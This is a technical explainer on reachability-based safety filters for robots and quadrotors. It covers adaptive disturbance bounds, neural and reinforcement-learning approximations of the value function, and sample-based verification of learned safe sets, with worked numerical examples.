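Suppose the robot's filter assumes a disturbance bound of 0.5 m/s² everywhere, but an unmapped ramp in the last half metre before the wall produces a larger disturbance. The edge of the safe set, V = 0, crosses the ramp, so the guarantee fails there. All states at the level V = 1 are at least 1 m from the wall and therefore off the ramp. If the fallback policy takes over at that level, the robot never encounters the larger disturbance.

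The reliable level cannot be determined in advance, so Akametalu and colleagues have the filter monitor a reliability margin. This is the distance from the measured disturbance to the nearest edge of the bound, divided by the largest such distance possible within the bound. For a bound of ±0.5, a measured disturbance of 0 gives a margin of 1, and 0.45 gives 0.1. The margin is negative when the disturbance is outside the bound. When the margin falls to a chosen threshold, the filter raises its takeover level V_L from zero to the current value of V, and the task policy may act only where V is greater than V_L. Further low margins can raise V_L again, and it returns to zero only when the filter receives a new model.

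For example, the robot measures a disturbance of 1 m/s² when it is 5 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, where V = 2. If the disturbance persists, the ordinary rule would let the robot continue until it is 3 m from the wall, and it would then crash at 1.7 m/s. The modified rule sets V_L to 2 and brakes at once, so the robot stops after 4.5 m, half a metre short of the wall. V falls from 2 to 0.5, which was impossible under the model, but braking early left enough room for the error. The proof does not cover this case, because it requires the margin to be positive when the retreat begins and the bound to hold along at least one level between zero and the current V.

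Fisac and colleagues replaced the reliability margin with a probability. Ideally, the filter would compute the probability that the disturbance bound holds everywhere on at least one level set of V between zero and its current value, and intervene when that probability fell too low. This would give a lower limit on the probability of staying safe forever. However, the calculation involves the joint distribution of the disturbance at very many states, and the numerical methods they had could handle only about 25 at a time.

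Fisac and colleagues therefore tested only the current state in their flights. Suppose that the bound of ±0.5 began as a 95 per cent interval around zero, and that new readings shift the estimated disturbance to 0.3 without changing its spread. The disturbance then has about a 78 per cent probability of lying within the old bound. If the designer has set the threshold at 80 per cent, the fallback policy takes over and keeps control until confidence recovers. The permitted action closest to the learner's proposal would be enough, but Fisac and colleagues impose the action with the greatest guaranteed increase in V, because a higher V is useful when the model is in doubt.

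A check at the current state can vouch for the bound only briefly. Let s be the distance from the true disturbance to the nearest edge of the bound. Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound will stay correct for at least

Δt = s/((L_d + L_D)·C),

where L_d is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change with the state, L_D is the same for the bound, and C is the greatest speed at which the state itself can move. In that time the state moves by at most C·Δt, so the disturbance and the edge of the bound cannot close the gap between them any sooner.

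If the robot's true disturbance is 0.3 and its bound is a uniform ±0.5, then s is 0.2 and L_D is zero. With C = 4 and L_d = 0.1, meaning that the disturbance changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per unit of distance in the state space, the formula gives half a second. The robot needs two seconds to stop from 3 m/s, so the local result covers only the first quarter of the manoeuvre, and it depends on a value of L_d that the designer has to assume. At an abrupt change in the floor, the disturbance can leave the bound without warning.

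### The quadrotor flights

Akametalu and colleagues tested their retreat rule on a quadrotor whose altitude the filter had to keep between 0.5 and 2.8 m. The 60-second reference path deliberately broke those limits. On the first flight they used a wide, uniform disturbance bound, and the measurements agreed with it. They then fitted a Gaussian process to the data and flew again with the larger safe set it produced. Five seconds into the second flight, the measured disturbance came close to the edge of the new bound and the filter retreated to a higher level, as it did several more times during the flight. The safe set they computed afterwards was larger than the first but smaller than the second, so the second had been too optimistic.

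In a harsher test, the filter started with a bound ten times smaller, and the lower limit was set at 0.2 m, where the quadrotor touches the ground. A standard filter without the check let the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the check, the filter immediately detected that the disturbance was outside the bound and kept the quadrotor retreating until it reached the state with the highest known V. The quadrotor stayed safe there and collected data for a better model. This interrupted its task for a while, which the researchers considered preferable to a crash.

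Fisac and colleagues flew three more experiments with a simpler model whose only state variables were altitude and vertical speed. In the first, the learner had to follow a path alternating between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. Every weight in its policy started at zero, so it commanded no thrust at first and the quadrotor fell from its starting point in mid-air. At the edge of the safe set the filter applied full thrust, and the quadrotor came to a hover just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb towards the path, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following it, with the filter intervening only in the steep descents. The quadrotor never crashed. This flight used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and no check on the model, so it is evidence for the basic filter with a generous bound, not for learning the disturbance.

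The second flight began with the same bound and a hand-tuned policy. After ten seconds of data, the computer fitted a Gaussian process with 95 per cent intervals and took about two more seconds to compute a new safe set. This set was too permissive near the floor, much as in the earlier tests. Because the measured disturbances kept approaching the edge of the bound, the filter repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from descending. A model based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two, and low confidence caused no more interventions after that.

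For the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s², which amply covered their model's errors in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a floor fan that blew at the quadrotor from the side and slightly upwards. The quadrotor had to use some of its control effort to stay level and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. It struck the ground repeatedly without the check. When the check was on, the filter detected the discrepancy near the floor and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight, even when the reference path led back into it.

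The theory does not cover the fan test, because switching on a fan changes the disturbance function that the proofs treat as fixed. The filter also used only the local check, which gives no guarantee for the whole flight. It probably helped that the airflow grew stronger towards the floor, because the quadrotor could detect the problem while it was still high enough to respond. Fisac and colleagues call the result strong evidence that the local check works well as a best-effort method. The test shows that a generous bound can fail and that a check during flight can prevent the resulting crash. But it involved only one quadrotor moving up and down in one room, with a motion-capture system supplying its exact position.

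### Updating the safe set in higher dimensions

With two state variables, the solver finishes in seconds. A model that includes sideways flight has ten (three for position, three for velocity, and four for pitch, roll and their rates), which is far too many for a single grid. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) combines three shortcuts to make updates possible for such a model.

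The computation first splits the quadrotor's game into two four-dimensional games and one two-dimensional game. This loses no accuracy as long as the quadrotor stays close to level, because its motion along each horizontal axis then involves four variables of its own and its vertical motion involves two. Recomputing the value function V for a new disturbance bound still took 3.1 hours on a 2015 laptop.

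As a second shortcut, Herbert and colleagues warm-started the solver from the V they had computed for the previous bound, which is usually close to the new one, instead of from the margin function. Earlier work had proved that this yields either the correct V or a conservative one. The warm start cut the update to 22 minutes. Finally, they ran the solver to convergence on a coarse grid and then refined the result on a fine one, which cut the total to about two minutes.

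In a simulation of the method, the quadrotor flew a figure of eight and met an unexpected wind in one corner of the room. As in the earlier framework, the filter fell back to a higher level of V while the computer calculated a new safe set. With the simulator and other tasks running on the same machine, an update took 206.6 seconds on average, so the quadrotor was confined to a small region for more than three minutes. This delay may be acceptable for a persistent wind, but it is far too long for a gust.

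Computing V is also only part of the delay. In their simulation of vertical flight alone, Herbert and colleagues introduced a strong wind near the floor and updated the safe set in 0.71 seconds, against 2.43 seconds for a calculation from scratch. The faster update barely changed the flight, because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the waiting time. The new model then showed that the wind was blowing upwards and helping to keep the quadrotor off the floor, so the filter let it descend again. The retreat had been unnecessary, but the filter had measured only the size of the discrepancy, which was not enough to show that the wind was helping.

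*A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* applies a similar method to other machines. The framework starts with a conservative safe set and revises it while a robot learns its own dynamics. Its test systems include a three-jointed arm and quadrotors. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) runs the solver on the robot itself, using a graphics processor to compute in real time.

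### Other ways of adapting

*Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that starts from an approximate model and becomes more conservative where the real machine behaves differently from that model in ways that affect safety. The researchers tested it on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, and report that the robot learned in the real world with minimal human intervention. The filter works with any off-policy learner, meaning one that can learn from actions it did not choose. This is useful because the filter keeps replacing the learner's actions. The researchers claim safer learning but do not guarantee that the robot will never fail.

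The safety game is too cautious about changes in a machine's behaviour caused by a quantity that stays constant throughout a run, such as payload mass. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) treat such changes as shifts in hidden parameters and adapt the filter to them, with a safety margin based on prediction errors. Their method doesn't solve a Hamilton–Jacobi game, and neither does *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which leaves parameters open in the safety proof so that the filter can use information gathered at run time.

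When a neural network supplies V, its errors may matter as much as errors in the disturbance estimate, and tightening that estimate does not correct them. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) addresses the network's errors by adjusting the filter's switching criterion during operation, based on the size of its past prediction errors.

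## Learning the value function when a grid is too large

Grid solvers become impractical at about six state variables. A neural network stores V as a formula instead of a table. The formula takes the state as input, so an extra state variable adds only one more input. Training adjusts the formula's many coefficients, called weights, step by step to bring its output closer to a target. The correct V can't be the target because it is unknown. One alternative is to train the network to satisfy the variational inequality, which a computer can check at any state without knowing the solution. The other is reinforcement learning, which compares the value of each state with the value of the next state.

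### Training on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained a network V_θ(x, t) on the equation, where θ stands for the weights. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

|V_θ(x, T) − l(x)| + λ·|min{ l(x) − V_θ(x, t), ∂V_θ/∂t + H(x, ∇V_θ) }|,

averaged over randomly drawn states and times. The first term compares the network with the margin function at the final time T, the only time at which V is known. The second term contains the residual, the amount by which the network violates the variational inequality, and λ sets its importance. Software can differentiate a network exactly, so computing H requires no neighbouring grid points.

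Suppose a half-trained network for the warehouse robot represents p − w²/4, which would be correct without a disturbance. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, its gradient is (1, −1), and full braking against the worst disturbance gives H = −2 + 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. The true V would give H = 0, so training adjusts the weights. It does so even though the loss doesn't include the robot's true stopping distance, which is 1.33 m rather than the 1 m implied by the network.

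A small residual doesn't guarantee an accurate V, however. The low constants that satisfy the steady equation have zero residual, and only the first term of the loss rules them out. Since that term applies at the final time, the correct values have to spread from there to earlier times. Bansal and Tomlin therefore began by fitting the network to l at the final time alone. They then drew samples from a time interval that reached further back as training went on, working from the end of the game to its beginning as a grid solver does.

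Bansal and Tomlin also changed the network's activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The popular ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This makes the network piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. That is a serious drawback here because both the loss and the fallback policy depend on the gradient. Bansal and Tomlin instead used the sine function, whose derivative is another sine wave. They compared activation functions on a pursuit game between two identical cars, the same kind of game Mitchell and colleagues had used to measure their grid solver's accuracy. Networks with ReLU and two other common activation functions had errors about ten times larger than the sine network's.

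The sine network, with three layers of 512 units, put 0.43 per cent of that game's states on the wrong side of the safe set's boundary. Training took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, a long time for a game with three state variables. The network's advantage appeared in games with more variables. When Bansal and Tomlin described the same game with six, giving each car its own position and heading, training took 17 hours and the accuracy hardly changed. A game with nine variables took 20 hours, and one with ten, in which two cars have to pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road, took 25.

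In the nine-variable game, one car pursues two evading cars. The full game includes positions from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other, but analysing the cars in pairs misses them. Computing a value function for each obstacle separately and taking the smallest value is the same mistake.

Bansal and Tomlin suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simple structure that a network can represent efficiently, but they do not claim to avoid the exponential growth in general. They also acknowledge that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes theoretical guarantees hard to derive.

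### Better labels and better samples

Training on the residual alone often fails on harder problems. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, point out that the learned function can be far from the true value function even when the loss is low. They also train the network to match approximate values of V, which they compute by model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans by simulating the consequences of possible actions.

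For a randomly chosen state, the computer tries many control sequences near its current best one. It simulates each sequence, records the smallest margin along the way, and keeps the sequence with the largest such margin. After several rounds, the best margin found becomes the label. Apart from simulation errors, this label can't be too high, because a known sequence of actions achieves it. For example, if the robot is 3 m from the wall at 3 m/s and there is no disturbance, full braking leaves 0.75 m to spare. If the search finds nothing better than braking at 1.8 m/s², the label is 0.5 m. This reasoning fails if there is an opponent, because the search would also have to find the opponent's best play. Feng and colleagues' systems have no disturbance, though later work has extended the method to two-player games.

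The network first trains on the labels alone. It then trains with both losses through the backward curriculum, while the program continually adjusts the relative weights of the two losses so that neither dominates. Random search works badly over long plans, so the program periodically computes new labels from short plans and uses the network's current V to score the state in which each plan ends. A final phase focuses on the dangerous errors, in which the network classifies an unsafe state as safe.

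Training on more states where V is near zero can also help, because the filter's decisions depend on V there and few randomly drawn states lie in that region. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, compute trajectories that only just avoid failure and train the network on states along them. A smooth trajectory that barely stays safe must be moving parallel to the edge of the failure set where it touches that edge, or it would cross. The program searches for such points of contact, then follows the optimal motion backwards in time from each one using Pontryagin's principle, which gives conditions that every optimal trajectory must satisfy.

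For the robot without disturbance, the only such point is at the wall with zero speed. Tracing full braking backward in time from that point for s seconds gives a speed of 2s and a distance of s² from the wall, so the trajectory consists of the states with p = w²/4, which are exactly the states where V = 0.

Dallas and colleagues tested the method on a model of a racing car with eight state variables and no disturbance, drawing 60 per cent of the samples near such trajectories. For comparison, they trained other networks with the same proportion drawn uniformly around the boundary. For a two-layer network with little training, the new samples cut the failure rate from 66 to 30 per cent. For a three-layer network, the rate fell only from 50 to 45 per cent, and longer training narrowed the gap and brought the rate down to 8 per cent. The new samples therefore seem to reduce the training needed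 more than they improve the final result. But over a longer horizon of 4.5 seconds, they cut the failure rate from 35 to 16 per cent.

The shapes of the learned safe sets were also compared with those from a larger DeepReach network, because no exact solution was available. A test on a real car is more persuasive. While a human driver raced around an oval track, the learned filter reduced the torque before the turns and changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians near the edges. The car stayed on the track throughout, and each decision took about 3 milliseconds.

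Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use the network itself to generate the training states. Each round starts from random states and simulates 50 steps forward, using the control and disturbance that would be optimal if the current V_θ were correct, plus a little random noise. Training then reduces the residual at the states visited, and the next round uses the updated network. The method needs neither labels nor a curriculum. Park and Tu also write the network as

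V_θ(x, t) = l(x) − (T − t)·ρ(x, t), with ρ never negative,

where training adjusts ρ. The network then matches l at the final time automatically and can never put V above the present margin.

They compared this method with residual-only training and with MPC-guided training, running a million simulations for each system. The table below gives the overlap between the states the network classified as safe and those from which the learned fallback policy avoided failure. The overlap is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 1 is a perfect match. Training times in minutes are in brackets.

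| System | State variables | Residual only | MPC-guided | Trajectory steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone moving vertically | 2 | 0.83 (0.4) | 0.97 (1.3) | 0.97 (1.0) |
| Two-car pursuit | 3 | 0.97 (1.1) | 0.99 (6.3) | 0.99 (3.2) |
| Small racing car | 7 | 0.70 (47) | 0.96 (306) | 0.74 (106) |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.91 (48) | 0.99 (118) | 0.95 (87) |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | 0.00 (18) | 0.98 (83) | 0.99 (51) |

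Trajectory steering is simpler than the MPC-guided method and performs nearly as well, except on the racing car. At high speed, that car's equations contain terms divided by its speed and by the square of its speed, so small simulation errors grow quickly. The training states then come from trajectories that the real system would not follow. MPC-guided training tolerates such errors better because it uses its simulations mainly to produce labels. The result with 40 variables is weak evidence about a walking robot with 40 variables, because the benchmark can have any number of subscribers, and Park and Tu ran it with up to 500 variables.

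The comparison may also make all three methods look better than they are when there is a disturbance. Park and Tu derive the test disturbance from the learned V, so an error in V can weaken the disturbance that should reveal it. The overlap also counts both kinds of error equally, although only an unsafe state labelled safe can cause a crash. Park and Tu report a separate figure for "precision", but it doesn't show how common these errors are, because the formula they print is the one for recall, the share of truly safe states that the network labels safe.

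### Learning from experience

All the methods so far need the equations of motion. Reinforcement learning can work from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, its margin, the action taken and the next state x′. When the controller acts at regular intervals and there is no disturbance, dynamic programming gives

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

A learner could start with any guess at V and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side, but it might settle on a wrong solution because the low constants that satisfy the steady equation also satisfy this one.

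Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) removed the ambiguity in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* by adding a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

Suppose two guesses at V differ by at most 1 at every state. After an update they differ by at most γ, because taking a maximum or a minimum cannot widen the gap. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting guess. According to Ganai and colleagues, the 2019 work handled up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit for grids, but did not include a disturbance.

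In practice the network learns Q(x, u), the value of taking action u now and the best actions afterwards. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, set out the standard procedure. The program stores transitions in a buffer, draws a random batch, and computes for each transition the target

y = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }.

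It then adjusts the weights to reduce (Q(x, u) − y)² and draws another batch. If the actions are continuous, trying them all is impossible, so a second network, the actor, learns to produce the action with the highest Q. The actor also serves as the fallback policy. The transitions may come from any policy, including an untrained task policy, because the target is computed as if the machine took the best action from x′ onwards, whatever it did there.

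### Why discounting is optimistic

The discounted value is never below the true V and is often above it. If the updates start from the true V, the minimum in the formula equals V(x) at the first update. The other term, l(x), is at least V(x), because V(x) is the smallest margin over a future that begins now. The update takes a weighted average of these two terms, so it can't lower the value. Later updates can't lower it either, because higher values at the next state never lower the value at the present one.

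The effect can be large enough to cause a crash. If the warehouse robot is moving at 3 m/s and is 2 m from the wall, it would need 3 m to stop under full braking against the worst disturbance, so V = −1. If the controller acts ten times a second, the smallest margin occurs 20 steps later. The discounted value gives weight 1 − γ to the present margin of 2 m, slightly less to each successive margin, and the remaining γ²⁰ to the final −1. With γ = 0.9 the result is +0.43, which wrongly classifies the state as safe. With γ = 0.99 it is −0.79, which has the right sign but is still too high.

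If a filter intervened only when the discounted value reached zero, it would start braking 1.6 m from the wall with γ = 0.9 and 2.8 m with γ = 0.99, instead of at 3 m. Under the worst disturbance, the robot would hit the wall at about 2.1 and 0.8 m/s respectively. A shorter time step makes the problem worse unless γ also rises, because the collision is then more steps away.

Training therefore usually raises γ gradually towards 1, which is called annealing. Starting with a high γ would make the updates converge slowly. An error in the first guess may take about 7 updates to halve at γ = 0.9, but about 7,000 at γ = 0.9999. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a schedule equivalent to raising the per-step γ from about 0.905 to 0.9999. At the upper value, the robot's discounted V would be only about 2 mm too high. The early, strongly discounted stage gives the network a rough estimate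 of V, and the later stages remove most of the overestimate.

### A learned opponent

With a disturbance, the recursion must also include the opponent's choice, so max over u of V(x′) becomes max over u, min over d, of V(x′). ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, trains an additional network to choose d. Training needs a simulator because this adversary cannot control a real disturbance such as wind. The controller and adversary act together in the simulator, and a critic learns the value of the resulting states and actions. Training adjusts the controller's weights to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary's weights to lower it. Ganai and colleagues classify the method as model-based and list its highest number of state variables as five.

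If the adversary has not learned to use the full disturbance, the learned V overestimates safety, just as it would if the disturbance bound were too small. Suppose that the adversary may push the robot with up to 0.5 m/s² but has only learned to push with 0.2 m/s². The robot can then brake at a net 1.8 m/s² in training, and the learned V implies that it needs 2.5 m to stop from 3 m/s. If the full disturbance occurs later, a robot that begins braking 2.5 m from the wall hits it at about 1.2 m/s.

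A poorly trained controller has the opposite effect. It fails to find the best escape, so V comes out too low and the filter intervenes too early. This reduces performance, whereas a weak adversary reduces safety. When both are weak, the two errors may partly cancel, so a plausible value at a few familiar states is not evidence that either network is well trained. Simulations against the same adversary won't reveal its weakness either, so sampling tests need an opponent from outside the training run.

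### Filters that need no model

A simpler approach uses ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards instead of tracking the smallest margin. Because future rewards are discounted, even a large penalty for failure has little effect on the values of states many steps earlier. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 that is 50 steps away lowers the current value by only about half a point. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compensates by making the penalty grow with time. Each safe state gives a reward of up to 1, depending on its distance from failure, and entering the failure set at step t gives a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty is at least 10 at any earlier step, and the rewards collected before failure add up to less than 10. The value is therefore negative in states from which failure is inevitable and positive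 in safe states.

Sue and colleagues' filter allows the proposed action if its Q-value exceeds a threshold and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. In theory the threshold is zero, but they raise it because the learned values contain errors. They tested the filter on a simulated car driving round an obstacle. An unfiltered policy completed fewer than 2 per cent of its runs without a violation. With the filter and a threshold of about 67, the safety rate was 100 per cent. The average return fell from 46 to 7, which was still the highest among the equally safe methods. The filter also achieved a 100 per cent safety rate with three task policies from other training runs, one of them purely random, and 98.8 per cent with a fourth.

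On hardware, the filter kept a soft silicone limb within 30 degrees of vertical, but only with a threshold of 90, which confined the limb to a small part of the region it could safely have used. The filter used no model at run time, but it had been trained in a simulator whose typical error was about 15 degrees, half the permitted tilt, and the high threshold had to make up for the simulator's faults.

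Kim and Kim's Deep QP Safety Filter learns a blending filter without a model. A blending filter has to know how fast V would change under each possible action, and engineers normally calculate this from the dynamics. In the machines Kim and Kim consider, the rate depends linearly on the action. One network therefore learns V, while another learns how strongly each actuator affects V and how fast V changes under the best action. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program (the QP of the title), to find the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

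rate of change of V ≥ −α·V.

The designer chooses α, and a larger α lets the machine approach the edge of the safe set faster. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter takes the action that raises V most.

Both networks learn from transitions recorded while the filter runs on random commands. The action in a transition is seldom the best one, so a target that ignored this would make V too low. Kim and Kim correct the target by adding back the loss in V that the second network estimates for that action. They prove that each network's updates converge if the other network stays fixed. In practice both change during training, and slowly updated copies of the networks keep training stable.

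For a simple system with a position and a velocity, the learned V matched the exact solution at time steps from 0.1 down to 0.005 seconds. Kim and Kim then gave the trained filter to a standard reinforcement learner that controlled an unstable two-link pendulum and a hopping robot in simulation. The learner failed much less often and reached higher rewards sooner than it did without the filter or with two other safe-learning methods. It did worse with a version of the filter that switched to the fallback policy whenever the learned value dropped below 0.2. In a million calls to the trained filter, the quadratic program always had a solution for the pendulum but had none in 0.23 per cent of cases for the hopping robot.

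In these results, a fully trained filter protects the learner. The filter starts its own training with random weights, so it can't prevent the early failures it learns from, each of which ends an episode. On real hardware, someone would have to accept those failures or supply data from elsewhere. The training also includes no adversary, so a positive V means only that the machine can stay safe in conditions like those it has met, not under every disturbance within a stated bound.

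### Filters that work from camera images

All these filters take the state as a short list of measured quantities. But a robot arm that clears a table may have only camera images, and the failure it must avoid may be a spilled drink, which is hard to express as a distance. A latent-space filter uses a neural network, the encoder, to compress the images into a list of numbers z. The critic then learns Q(z, u) using the same discounted recursion.

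The encoder may lose information that safety depends on. Suppose the warehouse robot sees the wall 3 m away in a single still image. Its true V is 2.67 if it is moving at 1 m/s and zero if it is moving at 3 m/s, but the image is the same. If both speeds are equally common in the data, training on squared errors gives the average, 1.33, which is far too high for the fast robot. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) addresses a version of this problem. Its filter uses a pretrained encoder that works from a single observation, so the authors added the measured velocities of the robot's links to the encoder's output. They trained one filter on four two-armed robots and tested it in simulation on a fifth, where it reduced the collision rate.

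The margin function l may also have to be learned. In the language-conditioned filter, a user states in words what the robot must avoid, such as disturbing certain objects. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision–language models, which answer questions about images, on deciding whether an image shows a violation. Such an answer gives l only two values, say +1 for safe and −1 for failure, which don't indicate how close the failure is. In the discounted recursion, a state that will inevitably fail after n steps then has the value 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive when n is at least 69. At ten decisions a second, the filter would therefore classify the state as safe until failure was less than seven seconds away. The vision–language model's mistakes would add to this error.

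The language-conditioned filter accepts an action only if its Q-value is at least a threshold ε, set above zero to allow for learning errors. Otherwise, it samples actions from the actor and from around the original proposal, and picks the passing action closest to the proposal. In simulated manipulation tasks, the filter reduced violations and transferred partially to constraints that were not used in training. But neither of these latent-space filters has equations of motion in which a designer could include a bounded disturbance. The designer can raise ε, but cannot say which pushes, loads or slippery surfaces the higher threshold covers.

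## Testing a learned safe set by sampling

Suppose a trained network overstates the warehouse robot's V by 0.3 m at a closing speed of 3 m/s. The filter doesn't brake until the learned value reaches zero, 2.7 m from the wall. Against the worst disturbance the robot needs 3 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.95 m/s. Under that disturbance, an overestimate of e metres at the moment of takeover causes an impact at √(3e) m/s whatever the approach speed, so even a 3 cm error causes a collision at 0.3 m/s. The error can go unnoticed in mild conditions, because the robot in this example still stops in time if the disturbance stays below about 0.33 m/s². It may do so hundreds of times before it meets a steeper slope.

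Feng and colleagues treat a network's safe set as only a candidate. A designer cannot compare it with the true V, which is unknown for the systems that need a network, but can simulate the fallback policy from many states that the network classifies as safe and count the crashes.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

A low training loss does not rule out such errors. In the formulation of Wang and colleagues, the loss is an average over sampled states, so a large violation in a small region barely changes it. The loss also measures violations of the variational inequality rather than errors in V, and small violations add up. For example, the robot's network might have learned p − 0.3w² instead of p − w²/3. This function violates the steady equation by only 0.1w, which is 0.3 m/s at a closing speed of 3 m/s. As the robot brakes against the worst disturbance, the violation shrinks to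 zero over two seconds. It averages 0.15 m/s over that time, which adds up to an error of 0.3 m in V.

That network still has the right fallback policy. Its value falls as speed rises, so the formula for the safe action returns full braking. Other errors can make the fallback policy fail even when the values are almost perfect. Suppose the learned value is exact except at closing speeds between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s, where the error follows one cycle of a sine wave. The value is 1 cm too low at 0.35 m/s and 1 cm too high at 0.45 m/s. Between about 0.38 and 0.42 m/s, the learned value now rises with speed, so the fallback policy accelerates the robot towards the wall. Above 0.42 m/s it brakes. The robot therefore slows from 3 m/s to 0.42 m/s, stays at that speed, and hits the wall however early it began to brake.

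Even a proven limit on the network's error would not rule this out. If the learned value is always within e of V, every state with a learned value above e has a positive V and lies inside the true safe set. But this only means that some policy can keep the robot safe from there. The rippled network is within e = 1 cm of V everywhere, and its own fallback policy still causes a collision. Raising the takeover threshold doesn't help either. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) corrects a learned value function by subtracting a constant, and points out that this leaves the gradients unchanged. The fallback policy uses only the gradients from the network, so it doesn't change.

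### Raising the threshold until the crashes stop

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, test the learned value and the learned fallback policy together. From a state x they simulate the fallback policy for a fixed period and record the smallest margin J(x) along the way. The run fails if J(x) is zero or less. The takeover threshold they want is

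ε = the largest V_θ(x) among all states x with J(x) ≤ 0,

which is the highest value the network gives to any state from which its own fallback policy fails. From every state with a learned value above ε the fallback must succeed, or ε would have been higher. The safe set above this threshold is therefore sound for the length of the simulated period. It may exclude states that a better policy could save, but the machine doesn't have that policy.

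Finding ε exactly would require searching the whole state space, so Lin and Bansal estimate it from random samples. They draw N states and simulate the fallback policy from each. If any run fails, they raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the starting states that failed, then draw N new states with values above it. They stop when every run in a batch succeeds, which took three or four rounds in their tests.

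A batch without failures doesn't prove that there are none left. If the fallback policy failed from a fraction η of the states above the threshold, N independent samples would all succeed with probability (1 − η)ᴺ. To keep this probability at or below a small number β, the designer needs

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − η).

For a failure rate of η = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 13,809 samples. A safe set with a higher failure rate would pass such a test by luck less than once in a million attempts, so the designer can claim a failure rate below 0.001 at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. More confidence is cheap, since β = 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of samples. A lower failure rate is expensive, and 0.0001 takes ten times as many. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula at all, which is why the test remains practical where grids are not. (Each round is another chance to pass by luck, so after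 four rounds the probability of a false pass may be as high as 4β. A slightly smaller β makes up for this.)

Lin and Bansal derive their guarantee from scenario optimisation, which replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. Their formula, N ≥ (2/η)(ln(1/β) + 1), is looser and would require 29,632 samples in the same case. They chose η = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, so they simulated 75,683 runs per batch.

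Lin and Bansal first tested a car with three state variables that moves at 0.6 m/s and has to avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 m. They deliberately stopped training the network after 8 per cent of the usual length. The test then raised the threshold to 0.37 m, which is more than the obstacle's radius. Of a million new simulations started from the remaining states, only three failed. But the network's errors were concentrated around one heading, and the higher threshold applied to every heading, so it also removed many states that the network had correctly classified as safe. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict where the failures would be worst, divided the states into ten groups by its predictions, and set a threshold for each group. This enlarged the safe set by 35 per cent. For a fully trained network, the test returned a threshold of −0.0016 m, meaning that the network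 had been slightly too conservative.

With three cars and nine state variables, the correction removed 26 per cent of the learned safe set. The failure rate afterwards was five in a million, the same as for a rocket landing with six state variables. These rates are far below the guaranteed limit of one in a thousand, largely because a network rarely completes 75,683 runs without a failure unless its failure rate is very low. Borquez and colleagues applied scenario optimisation to the network for their own simulated rocket.

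### Allowing a few failures

A single failed start with a high learned value makes this method discard every state that the network ranks below it. Extra simulations may even shrink the safe set, because they turn up rarer failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore keep the threshold fixed and count the failures. With k failures among N runs, the failure rate is at most η, at confidence 1 − β, if

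the sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i)·ηⁱ·(1 − η)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate were η, and for k = 0 it reduces to (1 − η)ᴺ. To certify a rate of 0.001 with β = 10⁻⁶, a designer who sees one failure needs about 16,700 runs, and one who sees five needs about 25,400. The formula assumes that the designer chose the threshold beforehand. Anyone who compares many thresholds on the same runs should test the winner on new ones.

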